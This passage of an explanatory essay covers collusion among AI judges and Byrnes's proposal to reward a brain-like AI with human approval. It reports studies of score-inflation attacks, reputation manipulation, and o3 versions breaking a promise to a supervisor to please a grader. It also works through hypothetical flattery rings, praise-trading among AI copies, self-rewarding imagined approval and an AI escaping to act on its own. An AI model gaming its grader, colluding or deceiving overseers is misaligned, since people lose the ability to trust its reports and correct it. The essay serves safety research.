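In the main test, the judges did not know whose answer they were marking. When the researchers revealed the names, some models' scores rose and others fell. If AI models were generally generous to other AI models, all the scores would have risen, so this result fits better with judges favouring some names over others. The order of the answers also affected the scores. The model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random.

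The study doesn't show whether two particular models favoured each other, because it averages the effect of names over all the judges. The models also had no reason to trade favours, since they didn't learn how others had marked them and got nothing for a high score. Marking down rivals could even have helped a model come first. The simulated conference reviewers who gave their allies top marks had been told that they belonged to an alliance. These 12 models were told nothing of the kind, and their marks were fairly honest on average.

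### When agreement hides the error

People who rely on many judges usually take close agreement as a good sign. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, show how misleading this can be. In their system, many people or organisations test the same language model and report its score. Those who report a score $s$ close to the median $M$ get a larger share of a fixed reward, in proportion to

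$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-M)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ depends on how widely the reports are spread. Someone who reports a score $2\sigma$ away from the median gets only about 14% as much as someone exactly on it, even if the distant score is the correct one. This is another form of payment for agreement, like the simplest kind of peer prediction.

To simulate collusion, the researchers took 100 real reports about one model, replaced some with the same inflated score, then removed outliers and averaged the rest. Honest reports gave an average of 71.90. Ten false reports raised it to 72.70, enough to put the model ahead of a rival that scored 72.46. With 50 false reports, the filter kept all 50 and only ten honest ones, because many identical scores make the usual spread look small and honest scores look like outliers. The error bars narrowed while the average moved further from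 the honest result.

The system makes participants commit to a score before they can see anyone else's, which prevents them from copying but not from agreeing on a number beforehand. The reporters in this simulation were not AI agents, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were, and running many copies of one agent takes little effort.

The main difficulty with votes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, is that they may not be independent. A hundred agents there may all belong to one person, like the fake pages in a link farm. Even if each has a different owner, agents built on the same model may like the same posts for the same poor reasons. To detect a ring, an investigator would need to know who controls each agent and which model it uses, and then check whether agents vote for each other more than those facts predict.

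### Training on other models' approval

In some experiments, the approval of other agents really is the reward. Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, trained pools of four to nine language models this way. Two models answer the same instruction, and the rest of the pool marks both answers from 1 to 10. Each model has a reputation $R$, which rises when its answers beat those of others. A judge's mark counts in proportion to its reputation, so the combined score of an answer is

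$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k R_k s_k}{\sum_k R_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the mark from judge $k$. As with PageRank, the approval of those whom others approve of counts for more. In one version of the method, the models learn to prefer the winning answers. In another, each model writes several answers to an instruction, and training makes the ones with the highest peer scores more likely.

The models improved instead of settling into empty praise. Hahn and colleagues tested them on 12 outside benchmarks, in subjects such as maths, programming and biology. The second version had the best average in all three pools, and its lead over an earlier method that also relied on peer judgement was 2.1% to 7.4%. The pools had no control over these tests, so the improvement was real. But training lasted only eight rounds of 64 contests each. Models that learn from their own majority vote can improve for hundreds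 of steps before they collapse, so a short run is weak evidence of what would happen in a much longer one.

The design also leaves little to gain from tacitly inflating every score. Training compares answers to the same instruction, so adding two points to every answer benefits no model, and the models learn nothing if every answer gets a 10.

Favouritism could still help a model, because a judge can score one answer higher than another. However, the method rewards a model for its answers, not for the marks it gives. A judge gets no immediate reward for favouring an ally, so training has no direct way to teach models to trade favours. It is more likely that most judges will give higher marks to the same kinds of answers, such as confident or flattering ones, and that every model will learn to write them without any trading of favours.

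Hahn and colleagues worry more about an outsider who controls one of the models. Such a person could manipulate contests to inflate that model's reputation, then use it to sway later judgements and spread bad training examples through the pool. Suppose two honest judges with reputations of 100 each give a poor answer 4 points, and the manipulated judge gives it 10. If all three have the same reputation, the answer scores 6. If the manipulated judge has raised its own reputation to 200, the answer scores

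$$\frac{100 \times 4 + 100 \times 4 + 200 \times 10}{400} = 7$$

Weighting each judge's ratings by its reputation reduces the influence of judges that the other agents distrust, but it gives more influence to a judge that has already fooled them.

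## Brain-like AI rewarded by human approval

Anyone who built a brain-like AI would have to decide whether to write a liking for praise into its reward function, whereas developers did not set out to give language models one. Byrnes published a long set of ideas about this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* on 8 July 2026.

Byrnes imagines that a research group has built a powerful brain-like AI that lies and cheats whenever that benefits it. The programmers know this and ask him what reward function to write instead. Other groups will catch up within a year or two, perhaps within months, and attempts to pause AI have failed. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, but he still wants to find the least hopeless plan.

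### What to keep and what to leave out

Byrnes starts from four human social rewards:

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |
| Their feelings while they think about me | Approval Reward: wanting them to like me | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights |

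He would keep the two rewards for friends and leave out the two for enemies. A simple way to do this is to make the AI regard everyone as a friend, so that $f$ in the formula for Anna's reward, $r = f \cdot a \cdot p$, would always be positive. This would also remove one of the ways humans come to collude. Anna can come to dislike a critic so much that she enjoys annoying him, but this AI would always find a critic's displeasure at least slightly unpleasant, as long as it paid attention to him.

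Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He is less sure that it could understand people. In his theory, we recognise other people's feelings by briefly recreating them in ourselves, so the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Byrnes wants both of the remaining rewards because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AI that cared only about how much pleasure people felt might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward works against this because it leads to pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what other people want. If sympathy is too strong, it will overwhelm this pride, and if it is too weak, it will have no effect. Byrnes expects a useful range in between, but nobody knows where it is.

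He doesn't claim that this would make an AI safe. When a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* asked whether an AI might game its own Approval Reward, he replied that he had "strong concerns" that the idea wouldn't work, but no proof that it couldn't.

### Choosing whose approval counts

To build such a reward, the programmers would first have to connect the reward function to the AI's concepts of human feelings. One option is to give the AI human-like emotions and let it learn to recognise them in others. Byrnes leans towards a second option, in which the AI watches a lot of video and forms its own concepts of joy, annoyance and so on. The programmers then look inside it for these concepts and label them.

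The AI would also have to think about people's feelings while it dealt with them. Byrnes would give it detectors for human faces and voices, and a small reward for paying attention to people. Video could teach it sympathy, but the people in a video aren't reacting to the AI, so it could learn about approval only from live conversation. For example, someone would give it a problem and say "great!" when the AI solved it.

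Programmers could choose whose approval the AI wants, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. The programmers could use a program that recognises particular people on video, and count only those people's pleasure as approval. They would have much less control over how the AI tries to get that approval.

### Seeming honest and being honest

Suppose the programmers pick a man called Hugh, who values honesty. They hope the AI will admire Hugh and come to take pride in being honest. Byrnes calls this the "person-first" route to pride, and he doesn't trust it. Hugh will sometimes approve because the AI was honest, and sometimes because it was charming or had a good excuse. These occasions have only Hugh's approval in common, so the AI will probably learn to come across as the sort of AI he likes.

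Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how it comes across, while a lie may come out much later or never. Some invented numbers show how good Hugh would have to be at catching lies. Say an unwelcome truth earns −1, a welcome lie earns +1 if he believes it, and a lie that he catches earns −5. If he catches a share $q$ of the lies, honesty pays only if

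$$-1 > (1-q) - 5q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Programmers might try to fix the AI's motives early, while good behaviour was still its main way of winning approval. Byrnes doubts such a period would exist.

Recent research on language models gives his worry some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI studied whether models do what their developers want or whatever the *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. They point out that the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

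To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

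Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
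|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second condition, the late version looked more honest than the early one, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

They also tried harmless conflicts, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the grader's average influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in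 another.

Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified the right target, but in three of the four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

None of these models had an Approval Reward like the one Byrnes proposes, and a grader has no feelings for a model to care about. But the study shows that training a model on a judge's verdicts can make it pay more attention to the judge, even when nobody intends this. An AI that wanted Hugh's approval could change in the same way.

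### Pride that starts with curiosity

Byrnes prefers a "desire-first" route, which starts from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. Programmers would make the AI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. It would then find people who love working things out exciting and begin to admire them, as Bob does with other wine lovers. Such people would approve of clear, honest explanations, so the AI would come to take pride in giving them.

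Curiosity alone wouldn't make the AI safe, because any AI with goals has reason to avoid confusion. Byrnes is interested in curiosity because it may lead to pride in being honest with others. He thinks his own scruples about honesty and his urge to share what he figures out developed this way. He admits the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar, but he argues that it is safer to copy a kind of person who exists, because we can study how such people go wrong.

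The least certain step is from enjoying something to being proud of it. Byrnes now suspects that it happens because thoughts about our own pleasure get mixed up with thoughts about other people's. This could happen even in an AI that knew that tastes differ. He used to think it happened because people assume that others share their tastes, but that assumption is often false, and an intelligent AI would soon notice. If his current explanation is wrong, the AI might love to understand things but feel no pride in telling anyone the truth about them.

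He concedes that nobody would have invented such a roundabout design without the human example. The design could break down when the AI gains new powers or learns to modify itself. He would also keep some ordinary approval from real people, because the AI is supposed to share its ideas with them.

This "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to work out how people could protect themselves from a dangerous superintelligent AI, then discuss the options with them. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, but says he hates it and expects it to fail.

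He thinks a more conventional helpful assistant would be worse. It would flatter people if it wanted their approval now, and it might brainwash them if it wanted their approval eventually. Even an assistant that took pride in being helpful might flatter people, because most of us don't think it's kind to keep arguing with someone who is wrong, as the nerd would.

But the nerdy AI could be mistaken, or people could ignore it. Byrnes expects any real solution to involve something drastic and unpopular, so people may not want to believe the AI even if it is right. It could also end up telling them what they want to hear, or care so much about the future that it escapes and acts on its own.

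### Flattering company

Byrnes worries about flattery, but he doesn't examine how an AI might collude with the people or machines that approve of it. The four routes below, and the numbers in them, test his design but aren't part of it. The AI could choose company that flatters it, trade praise with a circle of users, trade praise with copies of itself, or get its reward from approval that it only imagines.

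People often escape criticism by finding new friends. Byrnes's AI couldn't do this if only a fixed panel's approval counted, because praise from anyone else would give it no reward. But it might be able to choose which panel members to talk to. Suppose seven of ten members are easy to please, and three check its work carefully and dislike what they find. The AI gets a reward of $7 - 3 = 4$ if it talks to all ten, but 7 if it avoids the three critics.

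The programmers could stop this by deciding who talks to the AI and when. They would also have to make sure it listened. Byrnes thinks people tend to shut others out when that feels better, and an AI could learn the same habit. A reward for paying attention to people would help only if it outweighed the unpleasantness of listening to a critic.

Desire-first pride should make critics more attractive to an AI. An AI that loved understanding things would find a well-informed critic exciting, and in Byrnes's theory excitement makes a person's approval count for more. But the AI would be drawn to fellow enthusiasts for the same reason, and they might share its mistakes. Byrnes also notes that approval can change whom we admire, which then changes whose approval we want. In this way, an AI could move towards a small group of admirers without deciding to avoid anyone.

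The AI and a circle of users could also flatter each other. Limiting whose approval counts doesn't prevent this if the users are on the panel. When the AI praises a user's plan and the user is delighted, the AI gets both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. Neither the AI nor the user has to lie or make a deal. People already enjoy flattery from chatbots, and this AI would also enjoy their gratitude.

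The developers would probably be the most important circle of this kind, because they are likely to put themselves on the panel. Byrnes expects most builders of brain-like AI to dismiss the idea that it could cause human extinction. They would be pleased to hear that their safety plan was sound, and their pleasure would reward the AI for saying so. The AI would resist only if its pride in being right outweighed its pleasure in their approval.

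A circle can also lower its standards gradually. Byrnes considers an AI that obeys society's norms but slowly and unintentionally shifts them towards what it wants. In his post's imagined debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist replies that a far-sighted AI would notice this pattern and object to it. But if the AI had learned what to object to from the same circle of users, it might see the change as progress.

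### A thousand copies

A reader of Byrnes's earlier posts wondered whether an AI would value human approval at all. People don't care what birds think of their lunch, and an AI might care as little what people think and want the approval of other AIs instead. Byrnes answered that this depends on design details that nobody has worked out yet, including some that have no counterpart in human or animal brains.

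A simple example shows how little weight other AIs would need. Suppose that ten humans each count with weight 1, and 1,000 copies of the AI each count with weight $w$. If the AI does honest work, every human approves and the copies don't react, so it earns

$$10 \times 1 + 1{,}000 \times 0 = 10$$

If it joins the copies in praising one another for worthless work, every human disapproves and every copy approves, so it earns

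$$-10 + 1{,}000w$$

Collusion pays if this is more than 10, which means

$$w > \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 0.02$$

Collusion among the 1,000 copies would break even if a copy's approval were worth only 0.02 times as much as a human's. With a million copies, this threshold falls to 0.00002. Copies can also work much faster than people. If each of the 1,000 copies gave its approval 100 times for every human verdict, the threshold would be 0.0002.

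The example also assumes that every human notices the worthless work. If only $k$ of the ten notice and the rest still approve, the AI earns $10 - 2k + 1{,}000w$, and collusion pays once

$$w > \frac{k}{500}$$

If three people notice, the threshold is 0.006. If nobody does, any positive weight is enough.

Setting $w$ to zero would solve this only if the AI could always tell who is human, and it may not always be able to. A copy could appear on video with a human face and voice, perhaps Hugh's. If the program that recognises the panel members accepted 3% of the copies as one of them, at full weight, collusion would earn $-10 + 30 = 20$ on average, twice as much as honest work. These copies would be fake identities like those link farms use, and they would cost almost nothing to make.

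The AI might also come to regard its copies as people. Humans are not very precise at detecting other people, and Byrnes worries about an AI that cares so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it neglects humans. A copy that talks and seems to have feelings is much more likely than a teddy bear to be regarded as a person.

Limiting the combined weight of all the copies would be safer. If together they could never count for more than one person, collusion would earn at most $-10 + 1 = -9$, however many copies there were. But this requires the reward function to identify them as copies.

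Copies would also find it easy to cooperate. Anna can't be sure that Ben will keep his side of the bargain, but copies with the same motives and the same information will tend to make the same choice. Two copies of Claude have already praised each other at length with nothing to gain, and Byrnes's AIs would get a reward for doing so.

But pride in honesty might stop them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that human institutions work because about 99% of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them, which keeps the other 1% under control. Checks and balances alone would not be enough, because the people who enforce the rules could collude too. AIs that felt this pride might shame a copy that proposed trading praise. But this protection depends on few copies being willing to collude. If training left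 one copy willing, it would probably leave the others willing too, and there would be nobody to punish them.

### Living on imagined approval

An AI that can imagine being admired might be able to reward itself without anyone else's help. This would be reward hacking by a single system rather than collusion. Imagined approval is less rewarding than real approval, but the AI can imagine as much of it as it likes. Suppose the AI gets ten real compliments a day, each worth 1, and imagines 10,000 more (Byrnes's guess for an ordinary person), each worth 0.01. The imagined compliments are then worth 100 in total, ten times as much as the real ones.

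This does no harm if the imagined people judge as the real ones would. But one reader of Byrnes's earlier post reported replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character type they chose themselves. They soon began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, which had almost never happened before, and lost some of their old emotional reactions. This is only one person's account of their own mind, but an AI could do the same if it could choose its imaginary judge. It would have a strong reason to choose one who liked what it already wanted to do.

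An early computer model shows how imagined approval can both preserve good behaviour and corrupt it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a simple program to move around a grid of 25 squares. The program received 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver whenever it reached a green square, and lost 0.045 points for each step forward. Reaching a green square four steps away therefore earned it $0.4 - 4 \times 0.045 = 0.22$ points.

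After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. Moving forward now only cost points, while turning on the spot was free, and the program soon stopped reaching the green square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave it an internal model that had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. The program's total reward became

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1-P) R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the internal model's imitation of it. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. With this addition, the program went on reaching the green square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed. It could also learn to cope with more obstacles than it had faced before. In another version, the caregiver had rewarded it for moving a boulder out of another player's way, and it kept helping after the caregiver left.

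When the internal model had learned from only a twelfth as much data, however, the program reached the green square less and less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward increased. In one example, it went round in loops because its poor imitation of the caregiver rewarded it for doing so.

The simulation shows that an AI needs a good model of its judges before it can rely on imagined approval. It doesn't show what a brain-like AI would do, because the program had no feelings and no concept of a caregiver. The simulated caregiver also never came back to correct the model. Byrnes's AI would continue to meet real people, so its programmers would have to decide how much it should keep learning from them.

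### Whether to keep updating

Byrnes can't find a comfortable answer to this. If the AI receives a stream of labels marking things as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest, it develops gut reactions from them, and these influence what it wants.

If the AI keeps learning from new labels, Goodhart's law will eventually cause trouble. For example, new technology may create situations where the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If the AI stops learning from labels after a while, its reactions will become outdated, because the world changes and the AI comes to understand it differently. A reaction that once picked out dishonesty may no longer do so. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

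Collusion makes both options look worse, whether the AI keeps learning or stops. While it keeps learning, a ring of flatterers can gradually teach it that flattery is good. Stopping protects it from further corruption, but it will keep any liking for flattery it has already learned, and honest critics can no longer correct it.

Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values. If programmers lock in a belief such as "torture is bad", the AI can't grow morally, and its values may become brittle as its understanding changes. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the AI will want later.

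For a while he rejected each plan because of one side of a dilemma or the other. He then realised that both dilemmas would exist even if nobody could ever build such an AI, because human societies face them too. He now leans towards letting the AI keep learning and leaving its values open, as people mostly do. He hopes it would use its own foresight to protect what it cares about.

His favourite plan also postpones part of the problem, since the AI could think about a dangerous technology before anyone built it. But he warns that thinking hard about philosophy might be enough to change what the AI's concepts mean. If the AI does keep learning, its programmers will need to protect the feedback from flatterers for as long as it runs.

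### When nobody can catch the AI

Even with an honest panel, the AI may one day become too clever for anyone to catch it misbehaving. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the AI would still be decent then, and an optimist and a pessimist discuss the question in his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

The pessimist observes that when Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because he might really get caught. A much more powerful AI could find lies that nobody would ever discover, and then it would no longer picture getting caught. According to the pessimist, Approval Reward can restrain people only while they are similar enough in power to catch and shame one another. People do start to behave strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over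 others.

The optimist replies that people also care about the opinion of judges who can't catch them. Some want to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can gain anything by deceiving or brainwashing a cartoon character, because it doesn't exist. He also says that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. That is a weak example, since Lee's power was never absolute, and it is easy to name powerful rulers who didn't stay sane or humble.

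The optimist's better argument rests on Byrnes's own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is sure he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. So he doesn't seem to be mainly afraid of disapproval. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and he would hate to fail at that even in private.

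Byrnes's theory gives another reason for hope. An ordinary reward can respond only to what the AI does. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want to be seen following them, and would break them when nobody was looking. Approval Reward also responds to what the AI is thinking, so an AI planning a lie that Hugh could never detect might still feel ashamed when it imagined how he would see it.

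But the AI could avoid the shame by not thinking of Hugh, or by imagining a Hugh who understood. Byrnes concludes that decency can survive extreme differences in power, but only with the right setup. He warns that fear of getting caught is no substitute for decency, because a merely cautious AI would wait until it had a really good plan. Højmark and colleagues are similarly concerned that models that work for the grader's verdict have nothing to guide them when there is no grader.

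### If it is all about status

Some writers think Byrnes's view of human motives is too generous. He names Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, Wei Dai and the blogger Aella as people who believe that humans mostly act to raise their future prestige. They say it may not feel that way to us because people who deceive themselves about their motives are better at winning prestige.

If they are right, copying human motives into an AI would be very dangerous. Byrnes's pessimist imagines a superintelligent AI that wants humans to admire it. Instead of looking for flatterers, it would brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human now can.

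Byrnes agrees that prestige matters to most people, sometimes a great deal, but he thinks it explains less than these writers claim. He argues that "status" is too abstract for genes to build in as a goal. They can build in a reward for other people's pleasure, and this reward leads people to seek status but also to follow norms and take pride in their principles. Some people stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them. He also rejects the idea that we evolved to deceive ourselves about our motives. Without that idea, there is less reason to doubt people who say they aren't trying to impress anybody.

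One commenter asked how the truth-seeking AI would decide what to think about, given endless things to be curious about. The commenter thought that humans probably make this choice through an unconscious calculation about status. Byrnes replied that the AI should also have long-term goals, such as wanting the future to go well. He thinks that he and the commenter both care about this, and that they also enjoy figuring things out and take pride in their principles.

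This explains how the AI could choose its questions without wanting status, but it doesn't show what motivates the people Byrnes wants to copy. Someone who is honest among people who admire honesty gains status, so their behaviour fits both theories. Better evidence would come from people who lost the respect of everyone they admire by telling the truth, and then had the chance to win it back by lying.
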